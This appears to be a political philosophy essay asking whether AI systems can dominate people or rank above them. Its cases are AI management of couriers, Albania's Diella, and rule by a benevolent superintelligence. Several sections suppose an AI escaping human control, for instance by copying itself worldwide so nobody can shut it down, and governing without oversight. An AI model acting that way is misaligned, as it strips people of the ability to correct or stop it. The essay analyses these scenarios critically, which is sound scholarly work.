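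An off switch can give people more control if the system takes it into account. Kolodny allows that representatives can be doing the People's will when they act on how they expect voters to judge them at the next election. Similarly, if an AI agent treated couriers better because it expected the board to switch it off otherwise, the board would have some influence over how the agent used its power. But the board has this influence only if it can see what the agent is doing. Otherwise, the agent could escape the board's control by hiding how it treats couriers.

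Lazar (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Automatic Authorities*. He argues that people hold the power if a system simply applies rules they have programmed into it, or if its designers or operators can effectively control it. But the system itself may have power if its programming comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control effectively. His rough test is whether the system can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He says a system can pass this test without being conscious or a moral agent.

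Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that relations with bots still reduce to relations with the people behind them. Perhaps a chatbot can have some power of its own while its makers retain enough control to remain parties to the relationship. Power could then pass to a system gradually, and the system and its controllers might both have some for a long time.

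On Kolodny's view, when officials escape the People's control, the inferiority only moves, because citizens become inferior to the officials. But Kolodny counts only inferiority to natural persons, so when software escapes the board's control in the later stages, the courier becomes less inferior to the board without becoming inferior to the software. Oddly, she would then have less of a complaint about rank than before, even if her orders, her pay and her inability to object all stayed the same.

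This result is easy to accept if the board loses control by fixing a public pay scale for ten years, because neither a person nor the scale itself can then change her pay at will. It is harder to accept if the board loses control of an AI agent that sets her a new rate every evening based on what it has learned about how little she will work for. The agent then has the discretion her bosses used to have, and the only reason to say that she has no superior in this respect is that the agent is not a person.

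## Albania's appointment of an AI system as a minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a virtual assistant on a government website, would be the minister responsible for public procurement, through which the state buys roads, medicines and much else from private firms. Diella received this title before it had any power, whereas the software that manages couriers has a lot of power without a title.

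A person with that job would have an advantage over most citizens in all three components of rank. The title would bring her regard, the office would give her authority, and control of the tenders would give her power. Diella has some of these advantages but not all of them.

### What Rama announced and what the decrees did

*Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary of the announcement by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a system that would assess every bid independently. Rama promised that the system would completely rid public tenders of corruption.

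The legal documents gave Diella a much smaller role. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree. Article 2 of the decree, quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, also makes Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella. Three days later, Begaj appointed sixteen human ministers, who took an oath with a hand on the constitution. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet mentions Diella only as one of Rama's responsibilities. When journalists asked Begaj whether this was constitutional, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025).

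He had good reason to be careful. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person.

Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that a state body, the National Agency for Information Society, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella originally helped people find services and documents online. A month after the appointment, DW found that it was still giving visitors simple answers, and found no evidence that it made decisions. The government had not said what data it was trained on or who supervised it.

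In November 2026, Diella was still publicly called a minister. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that the "minister" had presented a new model of procurement in a video message. The government had not yet built the electronic system that the model needs, but Rama said that work on it was ready to begin, in a speech published on the government's website as Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would draw on more than forty public registers, so that firms no longer had to collect certificates before bidding. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Rama had announced fourteen months earlier that Diella would judge bids by itself, but according to the same page, humans will still make the decisions, with Diella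 helping them.

### The court case

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in law.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints its statement in full. The court considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees. It can review general rules, but it found that these provisions affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the members who brought the case were not a party to one. It can also check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that there was no office-holder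 whose eligibility it could check.

The court published its full reasoning a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it held that the rules about who can be a minister do not apply to Diella, because Diella is not a natural person with legal capacity. In law, Diella is a tool for processing data about tenders. It isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

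The opposition argued that a machine cannot be a minister. The court agreed, but concluded that this left nobody whose eligibility it could review, so the government won.

Kolodny's restriction to natural persons likewise means that, on his view, an Albanian has no valid complaint about being ranked beneath Diella, whatever Diella does. The complaint would have to be about a person, who is easy to find here because the decree names one. The court also held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, so anything the government does through Diella is legally the act of some official.

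### Who has the regard, the authority and the power

Diella's title has brought it a little regard, mostly from Rama. On 18 September 2025, he gave it part of his speaking time in parliament, and the avatar delivered a three-minute speech on two large screens. Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that opposition members banged on their tables and that the session ended after 25 minutes.

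The speech included the line that Diella has no personal ambition or interests. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that it also included a complaint that being called unconstitutional had hurt. If Diella has no interests, it cannot be hurt, and regard for it could not involve much, because regard includes a willingness to serve someone's interests. People could still be polite to the avatar, but a member who applauded it to please the prime minister would be showing regard for him.

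Authority is harder to assess because, in Kolodny's sense, it does not depend on legal powers. The court's ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Diella could have authority. If procurement officers came to approve whatever Diella recommended, it would have some authority, even though the officers formally made every decision. But it cannot have authority over bids until it has a part in evaluating them.

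The power lies in setting the terms of a tender. Suppose two firms bid to repair a road. Firm A scores 100 for price and 70 for quality, and Firm B scores 80 for price and 95 for quality. If price counts for 60 per cent and quality for 40, A wins by 88 points to 86. If they count equally, B wins by 87.5 to 85. Diella could do either sum perfectly, but an official who has seen the bids can pick the winner by choosing the weights. He may not even need to see the bids if he can write the specification. If only firms with an asphalt plant within twenty kilometres can meet it, there may be only one eligible firm.

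These are among the tasks that Rama wants Diella to oversee. If Diella proposed the weights and busy officials accepted them, the officials would have less power than they do now. Some of the power they lost would pass to whoever at the agency configured the system.

| | Regard | Authority | Power over tenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | A title and a speech in parliament | None in law, but some in practice if officials come to defer to it | None yet |
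| Rama | The credit or ridicule that Diella attracts | Over the government and, by decree, over Diella | Through the officials he leads |
| The agency | Little | Over the staff who run Diella | Potentially large, if it configures the new system |
| Outside suppliers | Some publicity | None over officials | Indirect, since they could change or withdraw the technology |

### Whether the office removes a superior or hides one

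Sparks and Jayaram's argument for replacing officials with software also gives some reason not to have a human procurement minister, since a human minister can reward firms that support her party.

However, Albania seems to have reduced this kind of discretion without Diella's help. In the Media and Information Agency's text of his speech, Rama says that tenders negotiated directly with a firm, without competition, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the latest full year. These are the government's own figures, and officials can rig a tender that is formally open. Even so, they suggest that ordinary rules can do much of what the empty office was supposed to do. The new model also moves purchasing from separate ministries towards one central body. Fewer officials would then be able to favour a firm, but each would have more contracts to award.

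Critics think that Diella hides the people in charge. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for the misuse of public money. The opposition made a similar claim from the start, although Semini noted that it did not explain how the concealment would work. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Even if Diella has no interests of its own, it depends on people who do. The investigation doesn't show that anybody used Diella to rig a tender, and a chatbot that chose no winners would have been little use for that.

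The decree makes Rama legally responsible, but in practice it may be harder to hold him to account for a particular contract. If a human minister gave her cousin a contract, voters could demand that Rama dismiss her, and he would lose an ally by doing so. If Diella's recommendations favoured the cousin, he could blame a fault in the system and order a repair. Voters could then only call for Rama himself to go, and few people would bring down a government over one contract. In Kolodny's terms, this would weaken citizens' influence over the superiors they already have, and so make their inferiority to them more objectionable, without giving them a new superior.

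So far, Diella has hidden superiors more than it has removed them, though it has done little of either. Removing a superior means taking decisions away from a person, and people still make all of these decisions. The title of minister mainly gives a false impression of who makes them. This could change if the government built the machine it first announced and set its rules in public. But the title would add nothing to the benefit, because a public rule for scoring bids works just as well without it.

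### Whether the title itself demeans people

Even if Diella never decides anything, Albanians might still find it demeaning to have a machine as a minister. Kolodny's theory allows for this complaint, because he thinks a law can express a difference in status without making anybody less safe or less powerful.

In the legend of William Tell, the bailiff Gessler hangs his hat on a pole and orders villagers to bow to it. They are humiliated because Gessler can make them bow, even though the hat makes no decisions and nobody thinks it outranks them.

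The best case against Diella's title is that it resembles the hat. Members of parliament are entitled to answers from a person who is responsible for what the government does, and Rama gave an avatar some of the time he had for answering them. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition ended up debating the avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. The following month, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning virtual assistants for members of parliament. Being able to use a high office for such a joke shows how little he thinks other people can demand of him. On this argument, Albanians are beneath Rama rather than Diella, and the title makes that public.

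A narrower complaint is that the avatar could lower the standing of women ministers relative to their male colleagues, if it suggests that women in office are ornamental. It depicts a woman in traditional dress, has no views of its own, and is used to speak for a government led by a man. Eight of the sixteen ministers who took the oath were women. The inequality would be between natural persons, so Kolodny could count it as objectionable inferiority without treating Diella as anyone's superior.

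On the other hand, nobody has to defer to Diella, and the opposition did not. Unlike the unequal assault laws in Kolodny's example, Diella's title does not clearly place one group above another, apart from the complaint about women. Suggesting that a machine would be harder to bribe does not insult honest officials, just as a shop does not insult honest cashiers by installing a till that records every sale.

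People also give titles to things that are not persons without lowering anyone's status. Talkeetna, Alaska, had a cat called Stubbs as its honorary mayor for about twenty years. But the town had no human mayor to replace, and the residents knew the title was a joke. Albanians, by contrast, need somebody to be accountable for how the state spends their money.

This suggests that whether the title demeans anyone depends on what it replaces. If Rama had shown the video after a full debate and then answered questions about procurement himself, the video would have been a harmless stunt. There was hardly any debate, though partly because of the opposition's own protest. If the government uses Diella to avoid giving answers it owes, citizens have a complaint about how the people who govern them treat them. They would have much the same complaint if Rama had sent a recorded message from an actor.

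## A benevolent superintelligence with no human in control

Diella has a minister's title, but people still make its decisions. An AI could instead have no title but the final say on everything important. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described something like this to *Life* magazine in 1970. He said that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, perhaps kept "as pets" if they were lucky.

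Many people who worry about this future look for ways to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, would go on caring about human interests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would not be enough. He thinks that people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree however well it treated them, just as a dog with a kind owner is still a pet.

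Suppose the AI is an agent but not a person, and nobody owns it or can switch it off, correct it or change its aims. It governs well and gives everyone's interests equal weight. Its subjects cannot look for their superiors among the people who control the software, as couriers and Albanians could, because nobody controls it.

### Sparrow's case against a friendly superintelligence

Sparrow starts from Pettit's early work, which describes a dominating power as "arbitrary". A power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder can use it or not as it pleases, and nothing forces the holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Tax inspectors interfere with people, but their power is not arbitrary if taxpayers can effectively challenge what they do.

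Sparrow adds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers have to listen to people and justify their decisions in terms people can accept, and if people remain unconvinced, something has to stop the rulers. As a last resort, people can overthrow a government. A superintelligence might be far better than any government at listening and explaining, since it could discuss every decision with each of its subjects. But the people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which is why its friendliness seemed so important. If its subjects were unconvinced, nothing would stop it. Sparrow concludes that it would dominate them.

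One could reply that a friendly AI might act only like a civil service, finding the best means to whatever ends people chose. Sparrow agrees that people can use AI as a tool in this way. But a government can dismiss civil servants who stop following instructions. If nobody could dismiss the AI, people would get what they chose only for as long as it kept following their instructions.

An AI certain never to want to harm anybody is a harder case, and Sparrow admits that it stretches republican ideas to their limits. He still thinks it would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he wonders whether something so limited would be an agent. Making its motives permanent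 would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

Sparrow's doubt about agency seems misplaced, since many people could not bring themselves to torture a child and are still agents. But this raises a problem for his exception. If being incapable of cruelty stopped an AI from dominating people, it would also stop a saintly king from dominating his subjects, and republicans insist that a kind king is still a master. The king's subjects can do nothing to keep him kind, just as the AI's subjects could do nothing to keep its limits in place. To be consistent, republicans should probably say that even this AI would dominate people unless those people had some control over its limits. This view is demanding because it implies that a power can make people unfree even if nothing could ever lead its holder to use it.

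Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test of whether people can look one another in the eye. A superintelligence probably wouldn't have eyes, and he doubts that staring into its security cameras would reassure anybody. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them. He also expects them to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react.

Sparrow treats the test as a measure of whether people feel dominated, assuming that such feelings are usually accurate. In his recent paper, Pettit asks instead whether another agent's power gives people good reason for fear or deference, whatever they feel. The difference matters if the AI really is benevolent. After decades of good treatment, its subjects might not feel dominated. They would pass the test as Sparrow uses it, but they would fail Pettit's version if power that nobody can check always gives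 people good reason for fear or deference.

Sparrow's conclusion is about freedom, but much of his language is about rank. He writes of masters, superiors and pets, and says that people could not have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence. Kolodny could agree and add that they could not have a relationship of unequals with it either. Even the comparison with pets doesn't describe inferiority in Kolodny's sense, because claims against inferiority hold only between persons. A dog is not a person, and in Minsky's future, where people would be the pets, their owner would not be a person.

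### When the domination would begin

Pettit distinguishes between an agent that can interfere with people and the mere possibility that such an agent will appear. This distinction helps identify when people would lose their freedom. On his view, an AI does not dominate anyone before it exists and has the resources to interfere.

Suppose a company is training a model that has a one in ten chance of leading, within five years, to an AI that nobody can control. People have good reason to worry about this, but no superintelligence dominates them yet. If the company builds the AI and can still reliably shut it down, the AI's power over people is not yet unchecked, though the company may dominate them through it. Now suppose the AI copies itself onto computers all over the world, so that nobody can stop it. On Pettit's view, it begins to dominate people at that point, even if it keeps doing exactly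 what it did before.

Under Pettit's awareness condition, an AI that was no longer under anyone's control but had not realised it would not yet dominate anyone. The people it dominates don't have to be aware of the domination, since Pettit allows that someone can discover years later that she was in another's power all along and was less free than she believed. If the AI ruled in secret and let people think that their elections still decided things, they would be dominated without noticing.

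Research on friendliness might cut the chance that the AI will ever mistreat people from one in ten to one in a billion. That would remove nearly all of the worry that depends on probability, but it would not affect the separate worry about being in the AI's power.

But we cannot tell from Pettit's distinction how to weigh the two worries. Most people would surely accept some domination to avoid a serious risk of extinction. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He still thinks they should regard this as a threat, not a promise, and concludes that they have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

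### What it means for an AI to have power over people

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people need not lose whatever power an AI gains, because there are two kinds of power. Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and nobody can have it unless somebody else is subject to it. Power *to* do things can increase for one person without decreasing for anyone else. For example, if a researcher cures cancer and gets rich, both she and her patients can do more than before.

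Bales then separates three ways people could lose power. They suffer domination if an AI has illegitimate power over them. They suffer incapacitation if they can no longer get food and shelter, make friends and build good lives. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement if it no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. In his example, people keep the Earth and run it as they like, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People's daily lives need not be any worse, but humans have no say in most of what happens.

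Bales mostly has in mind AI systems that don't care whether people flourish. A benevolent superintelligence would do better on some of his measures than on others. It would not incapacitate anyone, and by curing diseases and ending poverty it could give people far more power to live as they want. But people would be completely disenfranchised if it made all the major decisions.

Whether the AI would dominate people in Bales's sense depends on what makes power over them illegitimate, which he mostly leaves open. He borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, of a basketball coach who decides how her players train and who plays where. The coach does this with their consent and for their good, so it would be odd to say that she disempowers them. The AI also acts for people's good, and they can argue with it, as players normally can with a coach. But players can normally also complain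 to the club or leave the team, whereas the AI's subjects have nobody to complain to and nowhere else to go.

Bales points out that an AI has a reason to control people only if it is strong enough to do so but still weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. A superintelligence that had passed this stage might leave people alone. Republican theorists would say that it still dominated them, because it could interfere at will.

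Pettit contrasts this with inferiority as Kolodny describes it, which depends on whether the stronger party exercises or endorses its power and on whether the weaker one submits. His example is the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards Nora and regretted his legal power over her, Pettit thinks she would no longer be his subordinate, though he would still dominate her. A superintelligence that left people alone might resemble this Torvald, but one that governed them would not, because it would exercise its power every day. Kolodny therefore can't appeal to its restraint to deny that it is a superior, and has to rely on its not being a person.

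Bales also mentions that several AI systems might set up institutions to stop any one of them from abusing people. This would make people safer, just as a country's commoners would be safer if its nobles monitored one another. But if the systems could agree to change these institutions whenever they liked, people would still be in the power of the systems as a group.

### Three worlds with the same outcomes

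We can isolate what the ruler adds by comparing three worlds in which everyone's life goes exactly the same way. In each, the villager runs a bakery, and one October she gets a notice to close it for six weeks, on full pay, because grain is short. Everyone else gets the same notices on the same days in all three worlds, and the decisions are always good.

In the first world, the notices come from a mindless mechanism. Engineers who died long ago connected the granaries to the bakeries with sensors, locks and payment machines, and nobody can change the settings. In the second world, the benevolent AI considers the harvest, the weather and the villager's savings and decides that she should close. In the third world, a wise and unselfish human dictator decides, and no one can remove him.

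| What sends the notice | Does it dominate her, on Pettit's theory? | Is she inferior to it, on Kolodny's theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless mechanism | No. It may break down, but it is not aware of any power over her | No. It is not a person |
| Benevolent AI | Yes. It could decide otherwise, and she has no control over it | No. It is not a person |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, though his impartiality tempers her inferiority |

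On Pettit's account, the mechanism does not dominate the villager because it is not aware that it could lock her out of her bakery for no reason. This verdict is less obvious than it looks, because the mechanism comes close to meeting his definition of an agent. A thermostat comes close by keeping a room at a steady temperature in response to a reading of how warm it is, and the mechanism does much the same with grain.

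Kolodny would probably find something to object to in the dictator's position. If the dictator holds power only because this is best for everyone, and uses no more discretion than that requires, his position satisfies two of Kolodny's tempering factors. But his power covers everything, and the villager can neither escape nor influence it. She can point to him as someone who has more say than she does. As Pettit notes, Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary, so Kolodny might regard this dictator as much less objectionable than an ordinary one.

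The two theories therefore disagree only about the AI. Many people will feel that living under it would be more like living under the dictator than under the mechanism. That feeling supports Pettit's view that the AI dominates humans, but it doesn't show that humans are inferior to the AI, because domination alone would explain the feeling.

A better test is whether the villager has a complaint against the dictator that domination does not explain, and whether she would have the same complaint against the AI. She does seem to have one against the dictator. She could ask why he should decide for her rather than she for him, since they are both people and, whatever his talents, he began with no more right to rule her than she had to rule him. She could also ask why the AI should rule, but she could not complain that it had raised itself above its equals, since it was never one of them. She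 might object that it has no right to rule people at all, but she could do so without thinking that it ranked above her.

This gives Kolodny's restriction some of the support that his examples of states and companies failed to provide, but it is not conclusive. Someone who thinks that rank depends only on who can command whom will see no reason to care whether the ruler was ever an equal.

### Fear, flattery and submission

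The best argument that humans can be inferior to the AI is that they might behave as the dictator's subjects would. They might lower their voices near its cameras, thank it for things that were already theirs, and teach their children not to criticise it. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, such submission can turn greater power into superiority. If the AI's subjects submit in all the same ways, it seems arbitrary to say that only the dictator's subjects are inferior.

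The reply is that a ranking needs someone above as well as someone below. Farmers in many places have knelt and made sacrifices to a rain god. Suppose that no such god exists and no priest profits from the sacrifices. The farmers are submissive, but nobody is above them, so submission alone can't make someone inferior.

Unlike the god, the AI exists and could hear flattery and act on it, but a benevolent AI would not act on it. It decides according to people's needs, so a villager who praised its wisdom would get no more flour than one who insulted it, and the sensible way to deal with it is to tell it the truth. Sparrow's prediction that people would pander to a superintelligence is more plausible if they are unsure of its goals. The dictator in the three worlds doesn't reward flattery either, since the outcomes are the same, but he might enjoy it and come to think that he deserved it.

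Suppose the villager has bowed to a king for thirty years and then learns that software has been playing his part since the coronation. She might feel foolish or cheated. Now suppose she has obeyed what she took to be software and learns that a man was behind the screen all along, watching her and reading her letters of thanks. In the second case, but not the first, she seems to discover that she had a superior.

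Some people would have the opposite reaction and find it worse to have bowed to software. I suspect most of them would say, on reflection, that they were bothered by having humbled themselves before a thing with no claim to their deference. That is close to the complaint about Gessler's hat, and people who make it regard the software as too low to bow to, not as above them.

The reply therefore seems to succeed, provided that being above someone takes more than being obeyed by her. The argument from behaviour still shows that fear and habitual deference can make people timid and dishonest, whatever the ruler is. The AI's subjects could complain that this made their lives worse, which is a complaint about improvement.

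### Whether equal subjects are equal to one another

If nobody is above the AI's subjects, they might at least be one another's equals. Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute monarchy in *Leviathan* (1651), made a similar point about kings. He wrote that subjects in the presence of their sovereign, like servants in the presence of their master, are all equal and have no honour at all. He allowed that some may have more honour than others when the sovereign is away, but thought these differences disappear in his presence.

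This equality would include every person under the AI, whereas under a king it leaves out the king. This has an awkward consequence for Kolodny's account of democracy. He considers two ways to make the state's authority acceptable. One is to make its commands somehow the citizen's own, which he thinks is impossible. The other is to ensure that they are not the commands of a superior. Democracy does this through equal influence, but an AI that is not a person would do it too, since people would have equal opportunity to influence its decisions if none of them had any.

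Anyone who thinks something important would disappear along with elections must explain the loss in some other way or reject Kolodny's account. Pettit already suspects that Kolodny gives democracy too little importance. He notes that Kolodny's formal test for equal influence requires only that each vote would have the same chance of being decisive if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. Kolodny admits that a system with badly rigged electoral districts could pass this test.

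The AI's rule would not automatically make its subjects equal to one another. If the AI left existing property rights in place, landlords could still evict their tenants. If it appointed human magistrates and gave them discretion, they would be other people's superiors. If it answered petitions and only one person in twenty had learned to write successful ones, those people would have more influence than their neighbours over how everyone lived, and their neighbours would have an ordinary complaint about being inferior to other humans.

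A superintelligence could notice and correct all this by limiting the landlord's powers, doing without magistrates and helping the bad writers with their petitions. People might then be closer to equal with one another than they have ever been in a large society. Kolodny cares about how people actually stand to one another, so for him that would be a considerable achievement, though a republican would add that the AI could end this equality at any time.

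### Complaints that survive without inferiority

The villager could still complain that she is insecure. According to Pettit, a state could dominate its citizens if it could keep them in the country against their will, single out individuals rather than treat like cases alike, or impose whatever general laws it wanted. The superintelligence could do all three. It could promise to follow published rules and never to discriminate, but nobody could hold it to the promise.

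Pettit thinks that someone who loses out in a well-run democracy can put it down to tough luck, because the proper procedure would have produced the same decision even if no official had been hostile to her. The villager whose bakery has to close cannot reason this way about the AI, because even if it is following a procedure, it does so only by choice. If she trusts it, she can tell herself that it meant well, but that leaves her in the same position as the subject of a good king.

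She might also complain of lost self-government, though it is not obvious how much she has lost as an individual. In a country of thirty million voters, her vote almost never decided anything, and Kolodny is surely right that the state's commands were not commands she gave herself. The larger loss is collective. A people that governs itself can decide to build a railway, save a dying language or keep a festival that no sensible planner would pay for. Under the AI, they might get the same railway and festival, because it knows what they would have chosen. But they would not have chosen them, just as a student whose tutor writes her essay has not written it, even if it is exactly what she would have written.

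This is what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and it doesn't require anyone to be inferior to anything. It is less clear whether each person has a claim not to suffer it or whether it is simply a sad thing to happen to a species. If taking part in shared decisions belongs to a fulfilling life, as it plausibly does, Kolodny could count losing that role as a complaint about improvement. He would then have to weigh the complaint against the benefits the AI provides, and it might not outweigh them.

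It is also hard to say who should hear these complaints. Pettit allows that an injustice may have no culprit, and that people may have to complain to a bystander who can put things right, as they do when they ask the state to help workers who lost their jobs to new technology. Here only the AI could put things right. If it handed back control over schools and railways, people would still run them by its permission, like the worker whose boss lets her speak her mind at election time. They would regain their freedom only if the AI gave up the ability to take control back.

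### The argument among AI companies in November 2026

People who build AI have started to disagree publicly about whether to accept such a future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a view she often encountered in San Francisco, sometimes called "handoverism", that humanity should entrust its direction to a benevolent superintelligence. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose for humanity once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right aims. She objects that nobody has explained what democracy would mean in such a world or how most of humanity would consent to it.

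On 25 November, the dispute reached the heads of the companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Anthropic answered that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

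Executives elsewhere had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Mills, Elon Musk had recently repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors", which is nearly the same as Minsky's prediction, except that Musk did not mention luck.

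Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He said that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman had used for a gradual handover earlier that month. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him on this.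 But *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's own writing reasonably suggests that he supports a handover.

The executives mostly appeal to agency, legitimacy and self-determination. Apart from Musk's comparison of humans to Labradors, they say little about rank. We would expect this if the loss of self-government is a more serious objection to a benevolent AI than inferior rank.

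Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task fits Kolodny's tempering factors well in simple cases. A self-driving car decides only how to get its passenger home, and she can get out at the end. Other cases are harder to classify. Mills notes that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sketched a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. That sounds more like governing than completing a task. Bales also warns that many systems with modest goals could together leave people with little influence over civilisation, even if none of them aimed at this. A company could therefore refuse to let AI govern and still contribute to that outcome by using AI for individual tasks.

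Some people expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that people in the industry share it because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the only alternative he knows of that seems no worse is not to build superintelligent AI. Sparrow reached much the same conclusion because he thinks people would be unfree under even a successful superintelligence, while Mowshowitz thinks the other plans for living with one would fail or lead to something worse.

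A handover would also briefly involve a human hierarchy. Alexander imagines telling the AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. Whoever could give that instruction would have more power over everyone else than any dictator has ever had, and on Kolodny's theory everyone else would be inferior to them. This inferiority would end once they had given the instruction and could not take it back, because they would then have no more influence than anybody else. If a few people at one company gave the instruction without asking anyone, the rest of humanity would have a complaint about rank against them for what they did while they were still in charge. A worldwide vote could remove that complaint for the people who took part, but their grandchildren would live under the same AI without ever having had a vote.

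## Rule by an AI that is a person

Suppose the AI that governs the villager is a person, so that it matters morally for its own sake and as much as she does. Nothing else changes. It still sends her the notice to close her bakery, its reasons are as good as before, and nobody can remove it. On Kolodny's theory, she now has a superior, whereas she had none when the AI wasn't a person.

The AI's impartiality would weaken the villager's complaint but not remove it. In his replies to critics, Kolodny suggests that professors have enough power over their students that they must at least hold it for impersonal reasons and use no more discretion than those reasons require. The higher levels of the state have so much power that citizens also need equal influence. An AI that makes every important decision surely belongs in the same category as the state.

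### Whether a hidden difference can matter

It may seem absurd that her complaint depends on whether the AI is a person, since she can't see the difference. Suppose engineers turned the AI into a person with an update on Tuesday night. On Wednesday she would have a complaint she didn't have the day before, though the notice on her door was the same.

But relationships can depend on hidden facts about the other party. If a man already has a wife in another town, a woman who goes through a wedding with him is not legally his wife, even if she never finds out and their life together is just like a marriage. If inferiority is a relationship between persons, the villager can be in that relationship with her ruler only if the ruler is a person.

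More disturbingly, the engineers could end her inferiority with a second update that turned the AI back into something that is not a person, which would be close to killing it. But something similar is true of a benevolent human dictator. If someone killed him and installed a mechanism that sent the same notices, his subjects would no longer have a master. That doesn't make it right to kill him, and nobody thinks it shows that he was not their master.

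Most of her complaints do not depend on whether the AI is a person. She is just as insecure under either ruler and has just as little say. So someone who thinks the two would be almost equally bad does not have to reject Kolodny's theory. They can say that the complaints that apply to both rulers are more serious than the one that applies only to the AI that is a person.

Personhood also makes a new remedy possible, because the AI could give up its power and live in the valley as one citizen among others. It would have claims of its own, too. Kolodny thinks natural individuals stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other, so anything that can be a superior can also be an inferior. If the villagers got hold of an off switch and used it to make the AI work for them, its position would be close to slavery.

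### Three readings of "natural person"

All this assumes that an AI with a person's moral status would count as a natural person. The phrase "natural person" has at least three possible meanings: a biological human being, an individual as opposed to a collective, and a being with the moral status of a person.

Some of Kolodny's wording suggests that only humans can be superiors, but none of it is an argument for that view. In the summary of his book, he writes that "we, human beings, are conscious of social hierarchy". In his replies, he says that individuals seem to have claims against inferiority from birth, but he means that the claims don't depend on social context. His remark about the pecking orders of other social animals might seem to fit the view too, though he adds, in words that Pettit quotes, that "symbol and self-consciousness" have transformed this legacy almost irrevocably.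 An AI might share symbols and self-consciousness with us.

The second reading fits the contrast Kolodny draws most often. In his replies, he contrasts natural individuals with "collectives or artificial persons", and in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022) he likewise writes of inferiority to "another natural individual". He uses "artificial person" to mean something like a company. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, later use the term for AI systems that are persons, which Kolodny's contrast does not concern.

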